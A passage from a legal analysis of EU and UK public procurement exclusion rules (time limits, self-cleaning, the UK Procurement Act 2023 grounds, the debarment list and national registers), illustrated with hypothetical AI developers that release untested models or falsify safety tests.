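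If the "relevant event" were the conduct itself, the period for excluding Vossloh Laeis would have expired in 2014, three years after its cartel ended and two years before it was fined. The Court of Justice instead counted from the date of the competition authority's decision. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court summarises the reasons in VwGH (2023). Counting from the decision is consistent with the mandatory grounds, where time runs from a conviction, and makes the period predictable. It also reflects that an infringement counts as proven only once an authority has ruled on it.

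The ruling concerned agreements that distort competition, a separate ground from grave professional misconduct. But the same three-year limit covers both, and the court's reasons seem to apply equally whenever a regulator has established the misconduct. If no regulator has ruled, the "relevant event" is presumably the misconduct itself, and an authority relying on its own investigation would be wise to count the three years from that date.

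Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 October 2026 without carrying out tests that the law requires. A regulator investigates and fines it on 15 May 2030. The buyers are in a country that allows the full three years.

| Date | Event | Effect on exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | The developer releases the model | Buyers can act only on evidence they find themselves |
| 1 October 2029 | Three years have passed since the release | The period would end here if it ran from the conduct |
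| 15 May 2030 | The regulator fines the developer | The three years start, if *Vossloh Laeis* applies |
| 20 February 2032 | A ministry assesses the developer's bid | The ministry may exclude it, after considering any self-cleaning |
| 15 May 2033 | Three years have passed since the fine | The maximum period ends |

The ministry could therefore exclude the developer more than five years after the release. By then the developer would probably have withdrawn the model, and many of the people who worked on it might have left. But the ministry's concern is whether the company could release another model without testing it, and showing that the old one is gone would not answer that.

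### Appeals and fixed bans

Counting the three-year limit on exclusion from the regulator's decision creates a problem when the supplier appeals. In March 2019 the Spanish competition authority found that 15 companies had rigged bids for railway electrification work. Under Spanish law, that finding triggered a ban on public contracts, but in July a court suspended the ban for one company while its appeal was pending. Sanchez-Graells points out that the three years would still end in March 2022, possibly before the courts had decided the appeal. A company could then escape exclusion by litigating, even if it eventually lost.

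In the invented example, the developer could achieve the same result if a court suspended the regulator's finding in 2030 and did not rule until the summer of 2033. The developer would need the suspension because an appeal alone does not stop a buyer from making its own assessment. A Spanish court's suspension might not bind buyers in other member states, who could still take the finding into account.

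Some countries let a central body ban a supplier from all procurements for a fixed period. According to the Commission's notice, an authority must automatically reject a bid from a company under such a ban. Sanchez-Graells, in *First thoughts on the Commission's bid rigging exclusion guidance*, calls this misleading at best, because Article 57(7) sets maximum periods for suppliers that have taken no self-cleaning measures. Article 57(6) supports that objection, since it denies self-cleaning only to suppliers excluded by a final court judgment, and only in member states where the judgment is effective. A developer banned for three years by a ministry or regulator should therefore be able to present evidence of reform after one year.

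### Proportionality

Three years is the maximum period of exclusion, and excluding a supplier may be wrong even within that time. The Italian cartel case and *Delta* established that the authority must assess each supplier individually, so a notice saying "we exclude any AI company that a regulator has fined" would be unlawful.

EU law also prohibits automatic exemptions from exclusion. Some countries wanted to protect companies that confess to a cartel, and Spain's procurement law exempts them from its ban. In its notice, the Commission argues that a member state cannot oblige buyers to accept such companies in later procurements. It cites an order in which the Court of Justice said that a company with guaranteed access to future contracts would have no incentive to reform.

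The notice adds that exclusion reduces competition, so authorities should use it with caution, "especially in sectors where there is a limited number of active economic operators". They should exclude a supplier only if less drastic measures cannot ensure its integrity and reliability. This caution could help the largest AI developers considerably, because few companies can train the most capable models. A buyer might have to consider whether contract terms, such as a right to test every update before it goes live, would be enough. But such terms work only if the buyer can believe what the developer tells it, so they would be a poor remedy for a developer that had falsified its test results.

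### What self-cleaning might require of an AI developer

Article 57(6) and recital 102 do not mention AI, and the Court of Justice did not list adequate technical measures in *Vossloh Laeis*. The analysis below is therefore an inference from the general tests.

The developer in the example released a model without the required tests. To clarify the facts, it could commission an independent investigation into who knew the tests were missing and why the release went ahead. It would then need to give the findings to the regulator, and to the buyer where necessary, because an investigation it kept to itself would prove very little.

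The developer might also give outside evaluators access to the model and its test records. Private evaluators are not normally "investigating authorities", so giving them access could not replace cooperation with the regulator. But it could support the developer's account of what went wrong and show whether its new tests work. If no regulator had investigated, disclosure to evaluators and to the buyer might be the best evidence available.

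Changes to release procedures would probably matter most, because they directly address the risk that the failure will happen again. The developer could make it impossible to release a model until the tests are complete, and give someone outside the product team the power to stop a launch. It might also bar the managers who ignored the missing tests from release decisions. An outside audit could then check whether staff follow the procedure when a launch is running late. The directive's preamble mentions only an internal audit structure, so an outside audit is better seen as strong evidence than as a requirement.

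Self-cleaning measures must match the misconduct. Retraining a model that gives dangerous advice is a useful technical measure, but it does not deal with managers who ignored warnings about the advice. If the developer had falsely claimed that experts had tested its model, it would need a process for checking its public statements as well as better testing.

Compensation may be the hardest requirement to apply. A buyer can identify the damage when a faulty system has wrongly stopped someone's benefits, but if an untested model only exposed the public to a risk, there may be no damage to compensate. On the Commission's approach, the developer would not then have to find someone to compensate.

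### How a buyer without technical staff could judge the evidence

A town council buying a chatbot is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities is sound. Because the supplier bears the burden of proof, the council does not have to run its own tests. It can ask the developer to explain its evidence in terms a non-specialist can follow. If the explanation leaves important gaps, the council can find the evidence insufficient, but it must be able to say what those gaps are.

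If a regulator has issued a decision, that is the best starting point, and the council should in principle rely on it. The decision will usually describe what went wrong, so the council can compare each failing with the measure meant to correct it.

The council may also ask for help. In cartel cases, the Commission's notice recommends that buyers seek advice from competition and central procurement authorities. Such advice can be essential for small buyers. The competition authority can say, for example, whether a company really cooperated and whether the people involved have left. An AI regulator could plausibly give similar advice about a developer, although the directive does not oblige buyers to ask for it.

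Recital 102 also allows a member state to entrust the assessment of self-cleaning to another authority, including a central one. A country could have one technically competent body examine an AI developer's reforms, instead of hundreds of councils each attempting it. That body would have to finish in time for the procurement in progress. In the Commission's view, the buyer would still make the final decision on whether to exclude the developer.

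Without such a body, the council would have to rely largely on the developer's own documents, including audits the developer had paid for. It could still ask who chose the auditor, what the auditor was allowed to see, who can now stop a release, and whether that person has ever done so. Evidence that a new procedure has already delayed a launch is stronger than the written procedure alone.

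## The exclusion grounds in the UK Procurement Act 2023

The test for exclusion is in sections 57 and 58 of the Procurement Act, and the grounds are in Schedules 6 and 7. Several of those grounds are wider than their EU equivalents.

### The two-step test

Under section 57, the authority first asks whether a ground applies, and then whether the circumstances behind it are continuing or likely to occur again. If the answer to either question is no, the authority cannot exclude the supplier on that ground. (It can skip both questions if a minister has already put the supplier on the debarment list.)

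The second question is about "circumstances", a wider term than misconduct. Under the UK Government's guidance, it includes underlying problems such as a toxic office culture or the lack of a compliance function. Suppose a software company dismisses an engineer for faking a security report to meet a deadline. If managers still set impossible deadlines and nobody checks the reports, the circumstances are continuing. A likely recurrence can count even if it would happen elsewhere in the supplier's business and not threaten the contract on offer.

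The guidance requires the authority to satisfy itself that the misconduct happened and the supplier to show that it has self-cleaned. Section 57, however, requires the authority to consider recurrence "likely" and does not require the supplier to prove self-cleaning, so a supplier could argue that it is not excludable if the evidence is evenly balanced. In the EU, a supplier fails to establish self-cleaning if the authority is left with a reasonable doubt about its reform.

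British suppliers also have a stronger right to be heard. Before deciding that a supplier is excluded or excludable, the authority must give it a reasonable opportunity to make representations and provide evidence on both questions. The authority may demand particular evidence only if the demand is proportionate. In the guidance's example, an authority might ask for details of a business-wide reform programme after professional misconduct, but only for a summary of payroll changes after a breach of minimum wage law.

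### Evidence of reform

Section 58 does the work of self-cleaning. When an authority considers the risk of recurrence, it may take into account:

- evidence that the supplier has taken the circumstances seriously, for example by paying compensation
- steps to prevent a recurrence, such as changes of staff or management, new procedures or training
- commitments to take such steps, or to provide information or access so that others can check them
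- the time since the circumstances last occurred
- any other evidence, explanation or factor that the authority considers appropriate.

None of these is compulsory. The EU directive requires a supplier to prove compensation, but the UK Act gives compensation only as an example of taking the matter seriously. A British authority can also credit preventive measures that the supplier has promised but not yet taken, whereas the directive requires measures already in place.

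Under the guidance, a supplier's commitments to act should count for less than completed action and should not be enough by themselves. They should be specific and have deadlines, and the authority should have a way to monitor them, such as an independent auditor paid by the supplier.

The passage of time is also weak evidence by itself. Three years without further misconduct mean little if the supplier had no opportunity to repeat it. Evidence that someone tried to repeat it and the new controls stopped them is more persuasive.

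Cooperation with regulators also counts. The guidance uses the Serious Fraud Office's definition of cooperation as help that goes "above and beyond what the law requires". An authority should also find out what any relevant regulator expects of a company that is putting things right.

If both answers are yes, a mandatory ground leaves the authority almost no choice but to exclude the supplier. It may still award a contract directly to an excluded supplier where there is an overriding public interest, such as keeping critical national infrastructure running. With a discretionary ground, the authority must decide whether the risk outweighs the public interest in letting the supplier compete. It can consider how serious the misconduct was, whether other suitable suppliers exist and how exclusion would affect public services. It cannot consider the price of the supplier's bid at this point, or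 use its discretion to avoid answering the two questions.

### The mandatory grounds

Part 1 of Schedule 6 lists offences including corporate manslaughter, bribery, money laundering, tax evasion and running a cartel. Its fraud offences are much broader than the EU's because they include the main offences in the Fraud Act 2006, whoever the victim was. Unlike in the EU, a conviction for deceiving private investors with faked safety tests could therefore trigger mandatory exclusion. The same applies to a foreign conviction if the conduct would have been a listed offence in the UK.

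The grounds in Part 2, which do not require a conviction, cover certain tax penalties, decisions by the Competition and Markets Authority that a company took part in a cartel, serious failures to cooperate with a debarment investigation, and some threats to national security.

As in the EU, authorities dealing with a safety failure will more often have to rely on the discretionary grounds in Schedule 7 than on the mandatory grounds.

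### Professional misconduct

Paragraph 11 of Schedule 7 is the UK version of grave professional misconduct. The law firm Hogan Lovells observes that before the Act there was no clear central guidance on when a buyer could invoke the old ground. Parliament has now supplied a partial definition, and its wording differs from the EU's in several ways:

| Element | EU directive and case law | UK Act, paragraph 11 |
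|---|---|---|
| Proof | The authority can demonstrate the misconduct "by appropriate means" | The authority "considers" that the misconduct happened, or a "court, regulator or other authority" has ruled that it did |
| Meaning | Wrongful conduct that affects professional credibility (*Forposta*) | Includes dishonesty, impropriety and a serious breach of applicable ethical or professional standards |
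| Gravity | The misconduct must be grave | No general requirement, but a breach of standards must be serious |
| Fault | Normally intent, or negligence of a certain gravity | Not mentioned |
| Integrity | The misconduct makes the supplier's integrity questionable | The misconduct "brings into question the supplier's integrity" |

"Considers" sounds less strict than "can demonstrate", and it makes the authority's own view decisive. But the authority still needs evidence about the particular supplier, and more reliable evidence is more likely to be enough. A newspaper report might justify asking the supplier questions, but if the supplier denied the story, the report would be a weak basis for exclusion.

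Alternatively, the buyer can rely on a ruling by a court, regulator or "other authority". Under paragraph 11(2), the ruling must be that the supplier engaged in "such professional misconduct", meaning misconduct that brings its integrity into question. Regulators don't usually write their decisions in those terms. A data protection regulator, for example, will normally find that a company broke a specific rule. Read strictly, paragraph 11(2) does not cover such a decision, although the buyer can use it as evidence for its own finding under paragraph 11(1). The Act does not define "other authority". Since the guidance treats the Schedule 7 grounds as covering misconduct abroad, a foreign regulator's ruling can probably count.

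The definition starts with "includes", so its three examples are not a complete list. Dishonesty is the clearest example. A company that knowingly gives customers false test results has been dishonest, whether or not it belongs to a regulated profession. Impropriety is much vaguer, and relying on it alone would be risky for an authority.

The third example, a serious breach of ethical or professional standards, applies "whether those standards are mandatory or not". In *Forposta*, the Court of Justice had already extended the EU ground beyond formal professional codes, but it did not expressly say that breaking a voluntary standard was enough. Parliament has removed that doubt for the UK. This could matter to AI developers because many of their safety commitments are voluntary.

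A standard must still be "applicable to the supplier". A company that has publicly signed an industry code would struggle to deny that the code applies to it. It is less clear whether a code applies to a company that refused to sign when most of its rivals did.

Leaving out "grave" probably makes less difference than it seems. A trivial lie is dishonest but may not cast doubt on a large company's integrity, and the authority can consider how trivial the lie was when deciding whether to exclude the company.

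The missing reference to fault is more open to dispute. A supplier might ask a British court to follow *Forposta* and require intent or serious negligence. In *Apasen Limited v London Borough of Tower Hamlets* (2026), a case about home care contracts, the High Court judge remarked that the Act broadly replicates earlier legislation under different names. The judge also accepted a ruling on the old law as a guide to how much detail a procurement notice needs. Another judge could use *Forposta* as a guide in the same way. But the argument would be weaker for paragraph 11, because Parliament wrote a new definition there.

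### Breach of contract and poor performance

Paragraph 12 concerns a supplier's record with public customers, including foreign ones. It applies if:

- the supplier breached a contract, and the breach led to full or partial termination, damages or a settlement
- a court ruled that the supplier had breached a contract, and the breach had one of those results
- the supplier did not perform to the customer's satisfaction, had a proper opportunity to improve and failed to do so
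- a contracting authority has published information about the supplier's breach or poor performance under section 71(5) of the Act.

The UK differs most from the EU in the third situation. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software keeps losing appointments. The hospital gives the supplier three months to fix it, the supplier fails, and the contract expires without damages or early termination. A later buyer could rely on the UK ground because the supplier failed to improve, but could not use the equivalent EU ground, which requires a sanction.

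For the first two situations, the Act defines a "sufficiently serious" breach by its result, not by the harm it caused. A settlement counts, even though companies often settle to avoid a ruling on who was at fault. Foster, Calder and Fletcher (2026), in *How procurement processes are evolving*, ask whether suppliers must disclose settlements that are confidential or that contain no admission of breach. If the supplier admitted no breach, a later buyer may have to establish it for itself. Flanagan (2025), writing for the law firm Hugh James, expects more legal challenges over whether authorities were reasonable to treat breaches as sufficiently serious.

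In seminar slides from June 2026, the lawyers Griffiths, Hardy and Jackson describe a possible "domino effect", in which one authority's published complaint about a supplier could lead others to act against it. For contracts worth more than £5 million, authorities must publish at least three performance indicators and report on them at least once a year. They must also publish certain breaches and continued poor performance. Another authority can then use that information as a ground for exclusion. It may also be able to end an existing contract with the supplier, since the Act lets authorities terminate if a supplier becomes excludable.

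How well this works depends on what authorities choose to measure. According to Foster and colleagues, many pick three standard, "achievable" indicators to avoid putting off bidders. A supplier could meet all three while performing badly on something the authority didn't measure.

### Acting improperly in a procurement

Paragraph 13 applies if a supplier acted improperly in any procurement and so gained an unfair advantage in the award of a public contract. Examples include withholding information the authority requested, giving incomplete, inaccurate or misleading information, obtaining confidential information and unduly influencing the authority's decision.

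This single ground covers most of what the directive divides between two grounds. It is broader in that the information can concern anything in the procurement and the authority does not have to prove negligence. An inflated accuracy figure in a technical proposal would qualify, as would a false answer about past convictions. But the authority must find an unfair advantage, so a false statement that could not have helped the bidder would not be enough.

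Improper conduct in the current procurement has harsher consequences, because section 30 says the authority must treat the supplier as an excluded supplier. Under paragraph 13, buyers in later procurements may also exclude the supplier for that conduct.

### Threats to national security

Under paragraph 14, an authority may exclude a supplier if it concludes that the supplier or a connected person threatens UK national security. The test does not require misconduct, so a company that has obeyed every law may still be a threat because a hostile government could force it to hand over data or shut down a service.

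The Cabinet Office's *National Security Grounds* (2025), an annex to the exclusion guidance, divides the assessment into three tests. In its February 2025 version, the first test is whether the supplier could pose a threat. This requires all of the following:

- a foreign state owns, controls or influences the supplier, or the supplier is in a jurisdiction that creates such a risk
- that state or jurisdiction is known for trying to harm UK national security, or for activity that has this effect
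- the supplier's products offer opportunities for exploitation, or have known vulnerabilities or security failures
- its customers include bodies with sensitive sites, systems or data.

The authority then hears from the supplier and decides whether the supplier poses a threat that is continuing or likely to recur. Finally, it decides whether to exclude the supplier from this particular contract, considering any protection the contract terms can provide. Before taking any of these steps, the authority should check whether the procurement is sensitive enough to justify the work.

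Under the guidance, careless security would not be enough to exclude an American or British software company, because the first two conditions concern a hostile state. The Act's wording is wider and does not mention foreign states. An authority could argue that a company whose systems any criminal can break into is a threat, but that would depart from the guidance.

Under section 29, most authorities also need a minister's agreement to exclude a supplier on this ground. Getting this agreement may take around two months. Government departments do not need it, although the Cabinet Office expects them to work closely with its National Security Unit for Procurement. On 24 June 2026 the government updated the annex to explain the decision-making process better and "reduce legal risk", according to govdiff's *Procurement Act 2023 guidance documents* (2026), which tracks changes to government web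 pages.

The mandatory national security ground in Schedule 6 applies only to suppliers on the debarment list. A minister must first decide that the supplier poses a threat in relation to a particular type of contract, and authorities must then exclude it from contracts of that type.

Central government can also avoid the exclusion rules altogether by using the Act's national security exemption. *PPN 025* (2026), a Cabinet Office policy note of 19 June, names AI as one of four critical sectors, alongside shipbuilding, steel and energy infrastructure. Departments and their agencies must identify relevant purchases, consult the lead official for each sector and use the exemption where justified.

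The exemption removes a contract from all or part of the Act, whereas the exclusion ground removes a supplier from a competition. A department using the exemption needs a national security reason for buying the product outside the normal rules, but it does not have to find fault with any company or decide that a particular one is a threat. According to the *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026), the UK cannot guarantee continued access to AI for national security without enough control over critical computing infrastructure, a concern that does not depend on AI developers' safety records.

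For AI, the note applies to purchases worth at least £5 million that involve hardware, critical national infrastructure, or sensitive or personal data. A department could limit the competition to UK-based suppliers where this is justified. It must make the case for each contract, comply with the UK's trade agreements and still check the debarment list. It may not use the exemption simply to gain an economic advantage.

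### How far back an authority may look

The general time limit is five years, but Parliament set a shorter one for many of the discretionary grounds, including professional misconduct. The period starts with the conviction, decision or other event for mandatory grounds, and for discretionary grounds when the authority learned of the event or when a reasonably well-informed authority in its position would have known of it.

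Paragraph 15 of Schedule 7 sets these limits:

| Discretionary ground | Limit | Events before 24 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour market and environmental misconduct | Five years | Ignored |
| Insolvency and potential competition infringements | Three years | Can count |
| Professional misconduct | Three years | Can count |
| Breach of contract, including published breaches | Three years | Can count |
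| Poor performance, including published poor performance | Five years | Ignored |
| Acting improperly in a procurement | Three years | Can count |
| National security | Five years | Ignored |

For national security, an authority can still use any information that shows the supplier is a threat now.

The government's own guidance instead treats the three-year limit as a transitional rule that bars only events from more than three years before the Act took effect, leaving newer ones subject to the five-year limit. The Welsh Government repeated this reading in September 2026. This fits Schedule 6, where the three-year period for offences such as fraud ended when the schedule came into force. But in Schedule 7 the period ends "with the date on which the determination is made", and the law firm Gowling WLG also interprets Schedule 7 this way. Guidance cannot override an Act, so an authority that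 excluded a supplier over professional misconduct it had known about for four years would be open to legal challenge.

Suppose a company falsifies security tests in May 2025, and a national newspaper exposes the falsification on 2 March 2026. An authority choosing a supplier on 1 February 2029 can consider the falsification. By 1 June 2029, the authority must ignore it, because a well-informed buyer would have known about it for more than three years. On the government's reading, the authority could rely on it until March 2031.

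A later ruling can extend the time for exclusion. If a regulator rules on 15 September 2027 that the company engaged in professional misconduct that calls its integrity into question, that ruling counts as a separate event. Authorities could rely on it under paragraph 11(2) until September 2030, even though they could no longer make their own finding about the original conduct.

The mandatory grounds have separate transitional rules. Authorities must ignore convictions for corporate manslaughter or theft from before 24 February 2025, when the Act took effect, because these grounds are new. Convictions for bribery, money laundering and terrorist offences count for the full five years, even if they came before that date. Fraud convictions count only if they are no more than five years old and came no earlier than three years before the Act took effect.

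### The first court cases and the first year

No court appears to have ruled yet on what professional misconduct means in paragraph 11. The Apasen case may produce the first decision on a supplier's right to be heard.

Apasen is a charity that provides social care in east London. Anonymous whistleblowers accused it of corruption and financial impropriety. Its internal investigation upheld none of the allegations, but Tower Hamlets council commissioned its own audit from PwC. In March 2025 the council announced that it would award seven interim home care contracts without a competition, two of them to Apasen. In June it dropped Apasen, citing the audit, and went ahead with the other awards. Apasen sued. It claims, among other things, that the council breached the exclusion provisions by excluding it without giving it a reasonable opportunity to respond.

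The High Court did not decide that claim in August 2026 because the hearing concerned only whether Apasen could ask for the other suppliers' contracts to be set aside. If Apasen wins the claim at trial, authorities will find it harder to drop a supplier over alleged misconduct without applying section 58.

Another case, *Parkingeye Ltd v Velindre University NHS Trust*, may help suppliers that challenge an exclusion, although it was not about exclusion itself. A supplier that sues during the short standstill period after an award notice automatically stops the authority from signing the contract, but the authority can ask the court to lift the suspension. Under the old rules, the authority could usually succeed by showing that damages would adequately compensate the supplier. According to Griffiths, Hardy and Jackson, the court held that the public interest will now generally favour keeping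 the suspension. Suppliers therefore have a better chance of delaying the award if they believe that they lost the contract through an unlawful exclusion, or that the authority should have excluded the winner.

Most authorities have so far given the courts little to review. Foster and colleagues (2026) report that authorities are taking a "light-touch" approach and have not really changed their practice. Many procurement teams feel ill-equipped to judge whether a failure will happen again, and don't know what evidence to gather or how much assurance to ask for. This account is the impression of lawyers at one firm, not a count of decisions, but it is consistent with the low number of exclusions that the lawyers say authorities have reported to the Cabinet Office.

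The same lawyers found that authorities welcomed the national security ground but were reluctant to use it. Referring a supplier to a minister is slow and makes the decision political. Authorities worried about a supplier tend to rely on "more traditional ways" of making sure that it doesn't win.

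## The UK debarment list and its nearest EU counterparts

British authorities that hesitate to judge a supplier's record can leave some of that work to central government. Sections 59 to 66 of the Procurement Act set out how a minister investigates a supplier and adds it to the debarment list. EU law has no equivalent for national contracts, but some member states keep their own registers, and the EU institutions share an exclusion system for EU budget funds.

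### How a case begins

Suppose a government department excludes an AI developer for professional misconduct because the developer invented safety test results. Under section 59, the department has 30 days to notify a minister and name the ground it relied on. (Devolved Welsh authorities notify the Welsh Ministers, and their Northern Irish counterparts notify a Northern Ireland department.) If the developer challenges the exclusion in court, the department must also report the start of the proceedings and their outcome.

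A case can also start without an exclusion. The Debarment Review Service's *Debarment Protocol* (2026) mentions referrals through an online form, questions in Parliament, and cases the service opens itself after press coverage or its own market monitoring.

The Debarment Review Service handles every exclusion ground except those on national security. It was part of the Cabinet Office until 1 April 2026, when it joined the Government Commercial Agency, according to the government's web page *Debarment Review Service (DRS)*. The service only makes recommendations. A Cabinet Office minister decides whether to investigate a supplier and whether to add it to the debarment list.

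### How the service chooses its cases

The service has discretion over whether to investigate, and it applies three tests before it contacts the supplier. The first is whether it *can* investigate. There must be a reasonable possibility that a ground applies, and the event must fall within the time limits. The service must also identify which company in a corporate group it would be investigating.

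Next it asks whether it *should* investigate. Reasons not to include a court case that an investigation might prejudice, another authority that is better placed to act, and a time limit with six months or less to run. If none of these applies, the service assesses the case as low, medium or high risk on four criteria. One "high" is currently enough for it to recommend an investigation. The Debarment Review Service's *Risk Assessment Framework* defines "high" roughly as follows:

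| Criterion | What counts as high risk |
|---|---|
| Scale of public contracts | The supplier serves at least three government departments, holds a contract worth over £100 million, or meets another test of size |
| Essential services | The supplier's products contribute to at least one essential service, such as healthcare, energy or government services |
| National priorities | The events caused harm on a national scale, for example to people, the economy or security, or had international effects |
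| Public trust | Failing to investigate would seriously undermine trust in public procurement |

The first two criteria measure how much the public sector depends on the supplier, not how badly it behaved. A developer that sells to three departments would reach the threshold even for fairly modest misconduct, while a small company that deceived a single council might not, unless the deception caused widespread harm or a public outcry. The service can recommend an investigation below the threshold only in exceptional cases.

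A developer that has no public contracts and is not expected to bid for one in the next two years scores low on scale. The protocol also gives "the referral does not relate to a supplier" as a reason not to investigate. A developer whose model reaches government only through other companies may therefore never be investigated.

The last test concerns when to investigate. The service puts first the cases in which the events affected national priorities, even if only locally. It does not pause an investigation to start a more urgent one.

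### The investigation

Under section 60, the supplier must receive a notice stating the grounds under investigation and how it can respond. The minister can require contracting authorities to hand over documents, but can only request them from the supplier. If the supplier refuses, however, its failure to cooperate is a mandatory ground if the minister considers it serious enough. A developer that withheld its test records could therefore be worse off than one found guilty of professional misconduct, which is only a discretionary ground.

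The investigators apply the same two-step test as a contracting authority. They may consult specialists from other public bodies about the exclusion ground or the supplier's evidence of reform. This could help a lot in an AI case, because few contracting authorities could judge a developer's new testing procedures themselves.

A supplier that fails both steps doesn't automatically go on the list. The investigators also weigh what the Debarment Review Service calls "relevant factors", including the supplier's existing contracts, the cost of replacing it, investment in the UK, the likely public reaction and any diplomatic consequences. If the government depends on a supplier, the large contracts that made an investigation more likely may also persuade the minister that listing the company would do too much damage.

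The minister gives an initial view, sends the supplier a draft report, and considers the supplier's comments before making a final decision. Before listing a supplier, the minister must also consult the Welsh Ministers and a Northern Ireland department, which can run their own investigations, but only a UK minister can list a supplier. The minister may monitor the supplier's promised reforms instead of listing it.

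Under section 61, the minister must normally publish the report whatever the result, leaving out material only to protect national security or, in some cases, commercially sensitive information. Other authorities can use the report in their own assessments even if it does not lead to a listing, for example if it finds that a developer misled its customers but has since reformed.

### Standstill, appeals and closed hearings

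After deciding to list a supplier, the minister must notify it and wait eight working days, starting on the day of the notice. During this standstill period, the supplier can ask the court to suspend the decision. If the minister knows about the application, the supplier stays off the list until the court has dealt with the application. The court must consider the public interest in keeping contracts away from risky suppliers and the financial harm that listing would cause the supplier.

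A supplier has 30 days to appeal, starting when it knew or should have known of the decision. It must show that the minister made a material mistake of law, so a developer could not win just by persuading a judge that its new safety procedures were better than the minister thought. If the appeal succeeds, the court can set the decision aside and order compensation for the cost of bids that failed because of the listing, but Parliament did not provide for lost profits.

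Only suppliers from the UK or from states with a relevant trade agreement can appeal under section 65. That includes American developers, through the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, but probably not a Chinese developer bidding in its own name.

The law firm Jenner & Block's *UK Government Suppliers Need to Mind Their Ps and Qs* advises suppliers to act during the standstill period, before the listing takes effect. The firm also argues that the Act gives the Cabinet Office very wide discretion to debar suppliers "on potentially tenuous grounds". It gives the example of national security, where courts have tended to defer to ministers. The limited right of appeal adds to this concern, because a supplier cannot ask the court to reweigh the evidence.

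Section 66 extends the "closed material procedure" to debarment. Everyone except the government's side leaves the courtroom while the judge hears sensitive material, so the supplier may not hear all the evidence. The government's *Guidance on Debarment* (2024) says this is likely only in very limited circumstances, such as a listing on national security grounds.

### What an entry obliges authorities to do

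Each entry on the list names the supplier, states the exclusion ground and whether it is mandatory or discretionary, and gives the date on which the minister expects the ground to stop applying. Authorities must check the list before they let a supplier take part in a procurement, at each later stage where they decide who continues, and before they award the contract.

If the entry is on a mandatory ground, the authority must exclude the supplier. There are three exceptions:

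- Private utilities may treat the supplier as excludable, so they have a choice.
- A mandatory national security entry applies only to the kinds of contract it describes.
- Any authority may award a contract directly to the supplier, without a competition, if there is an overriding public interest.

If a supplier is listed on a discretionary ground, the authority still decides whether to exclude it, but no longer has to establish that the ground applies or that there is a risk of recurrence. Under the guidance, authorities should let such a supplier bid only if they have good reasons, such as a lack of alternatives or the low risk of the contract.

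A listing for professional misconduct would be of this second kind, so it would not amount to a government-wide ban. If a minister listed a developer for inventing test results, a hospital could refuse to buy from it while a university went ahead. The listing would make refusal much easier, because the hospital could rely on the minister's findings.

Listing can also give an authority the right to terminate a supplier's existing contract. The authority doesn't have to use that right, and a department that has built a service around one developer's model may well decide not to.

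### How long an entry lasts

According to the guidance, a supplier will usually stay on the list for up to five years. But for professional misconduct, the three-year limit in Schedule 7 appears to apply, starting when the minister knew or should have known of the event. Time spent on the investigation counts towards the three years.

Suppose a national newspaper reveals in March 2027 that a developer invented its test results. The minister investigates, hears the developer's response and adds the developer to the debarment list in September 2028. On the three-year reading, the entry would expire in March 2030, after only 18 months. If the service had received the referral in October 2029, it might have declined the case because too little time was left.

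A supplier can apply for removal at any time, but the minister has to consider the application only if circumstances have materially changed or there is significant new information. A developer that had completed an independent audit of its release procedures could probably meet this condition. The minister must remove an entry once satisfied that the supplier is no longer excluded or excludable on the ground for which it was listed.

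### National security cases

The National Security Unit for Procurement, which has stayed in the Cabinet Office, handles debarment on national security grounds. Anyone can refer a supplier to it. Under section 60, ministers must also keep under review whether to investigate particular suppliers, because authorities may be unknowingly giving contracts to a security threat.

According to the National Security Unit for Procurement's *National Security Debarment Protocol Summary* (2026), a minister may open an investigation on a reasonable suspicion that the supplier, or someone connected with it, might be a threat. The unit does not use the four risk criteria, but it looks at foreign control, technical weaknesses and access to sensitive customers, much as a contracting authority would. It also considers how strong the evidence is and whether the government could deal with the threat in another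 way.

If both national security grounds apply, the unit recommends one. A mandatory entry can cover only certain products, places or customers. For instance, a minister could bar a developer from supplying AI models to sensitive government sites but leave it free to sell to schools. A discretionary entry covers all types of contract but lets each authority decide whether to exclude the supplier, subject to the usual ministerial agreement.

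The Cabinet Office regards these decisions as "quasi-judicial", so the minister must give relevant evidence its due weight and ignore political considerations. The minister may, however, take diplomatic and economic effects into account. Diplomatic considerations may be hard to separate from political ones in practice, particularly if the supplier is a large company from an allied country.

### Why the EU directive has no common list

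According to an article for the American Bar Association, the two main models are those of the United States, which "debars" contractors, and the EU, which "excludes" them. The UK now does both, while the EU's 2014 directive provides only for exclusion and creates no EU-wide list of unreliable suppliers.

If a Dutch ministry excludes a developer for grave professional misconduct, the decision applies only to that procurement. A Spanish ministry may never hear of it unless the developer discloses the misconduct in its self-declaration or a rival raises it. Even then, the Spanish ministry has to make its own assessment.

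Member states can keep central registers, but the Court of Justice's rulings limit what these can do. In the Portuguese railway case, for example, the Court held that a state may not leave exclusion for past anticompetitive conduct entirely to its competition authority. Germany and Lithuania have taken quite different approaches.

### Germany's competition register

Germany's federal competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, keeps a national register of companies with convictions or fines for certain economic offences, including bribery, money laundering, tax evasion, serious competition infringements and some breaches of labour law. Public buyers must normally consult it before awarding a contract worth €30,000 or more.

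A buyer that finds a company's offence in the register applies the ordinary procurement rules to decide whether to exclude it, because an entry does not itself exclude anyone. The entry is deleted after three or five years, depending on the offence, but a company that has reformed can ask the Bundeskartellamt to delete it early. After deletion, buyers may no longer hold the offence against the company, so one specialist body can decide for the whole country whether a company's self-cleaning is sufficient.

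The register would be less useful in an AI safety case because it covers only the offences listed in the German statute. It would include a fine for price fixing, but not one for skipping a safety test unless legislators had added that offence. A German buyer could still exclude the developer, but would have to find out about the fine another way.

### Lithuania's list and *HSC Baltic*

Lithuania keeps a public list of unreliable suppliers. When a buyer ends a public contract because the supplier seriously failed to perform it, the supplier can be added to the list, and other public buyers across the country may then exclude it.

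The Court of Justice considered the list in *HSC Baltic* (C-682/21), decided in January 2023. The city of Vilnius had hired a group of companies for a construction project, but ended the contract after the group's leader became insolvent and the work fell behind. The other members, including HSC Baltic, were then added to the list, although they blamed the leader for the failure.

The court held that a member state may not automatically list every company in a group when a buyer ends the group's contract. Each company must have the chance to show that it did not cause the failure and could not reasonably have done more to put it right. It must also be able to challenge its listing in court. The ruling did not prohibit national lists, but it required the same individual assessment for them that the court already required of buyers.

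An AI developer might benefit from this if it bid jointly with a software company. If the ministry cancelled the contract because the software company never finished the user interface, the developer could argue that its model worked and that it had no control over its partner's delays. If the ministry cancelled because the model behaved unsafely, the software company could make the same argument about the developer.

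### The EU institutions' own system

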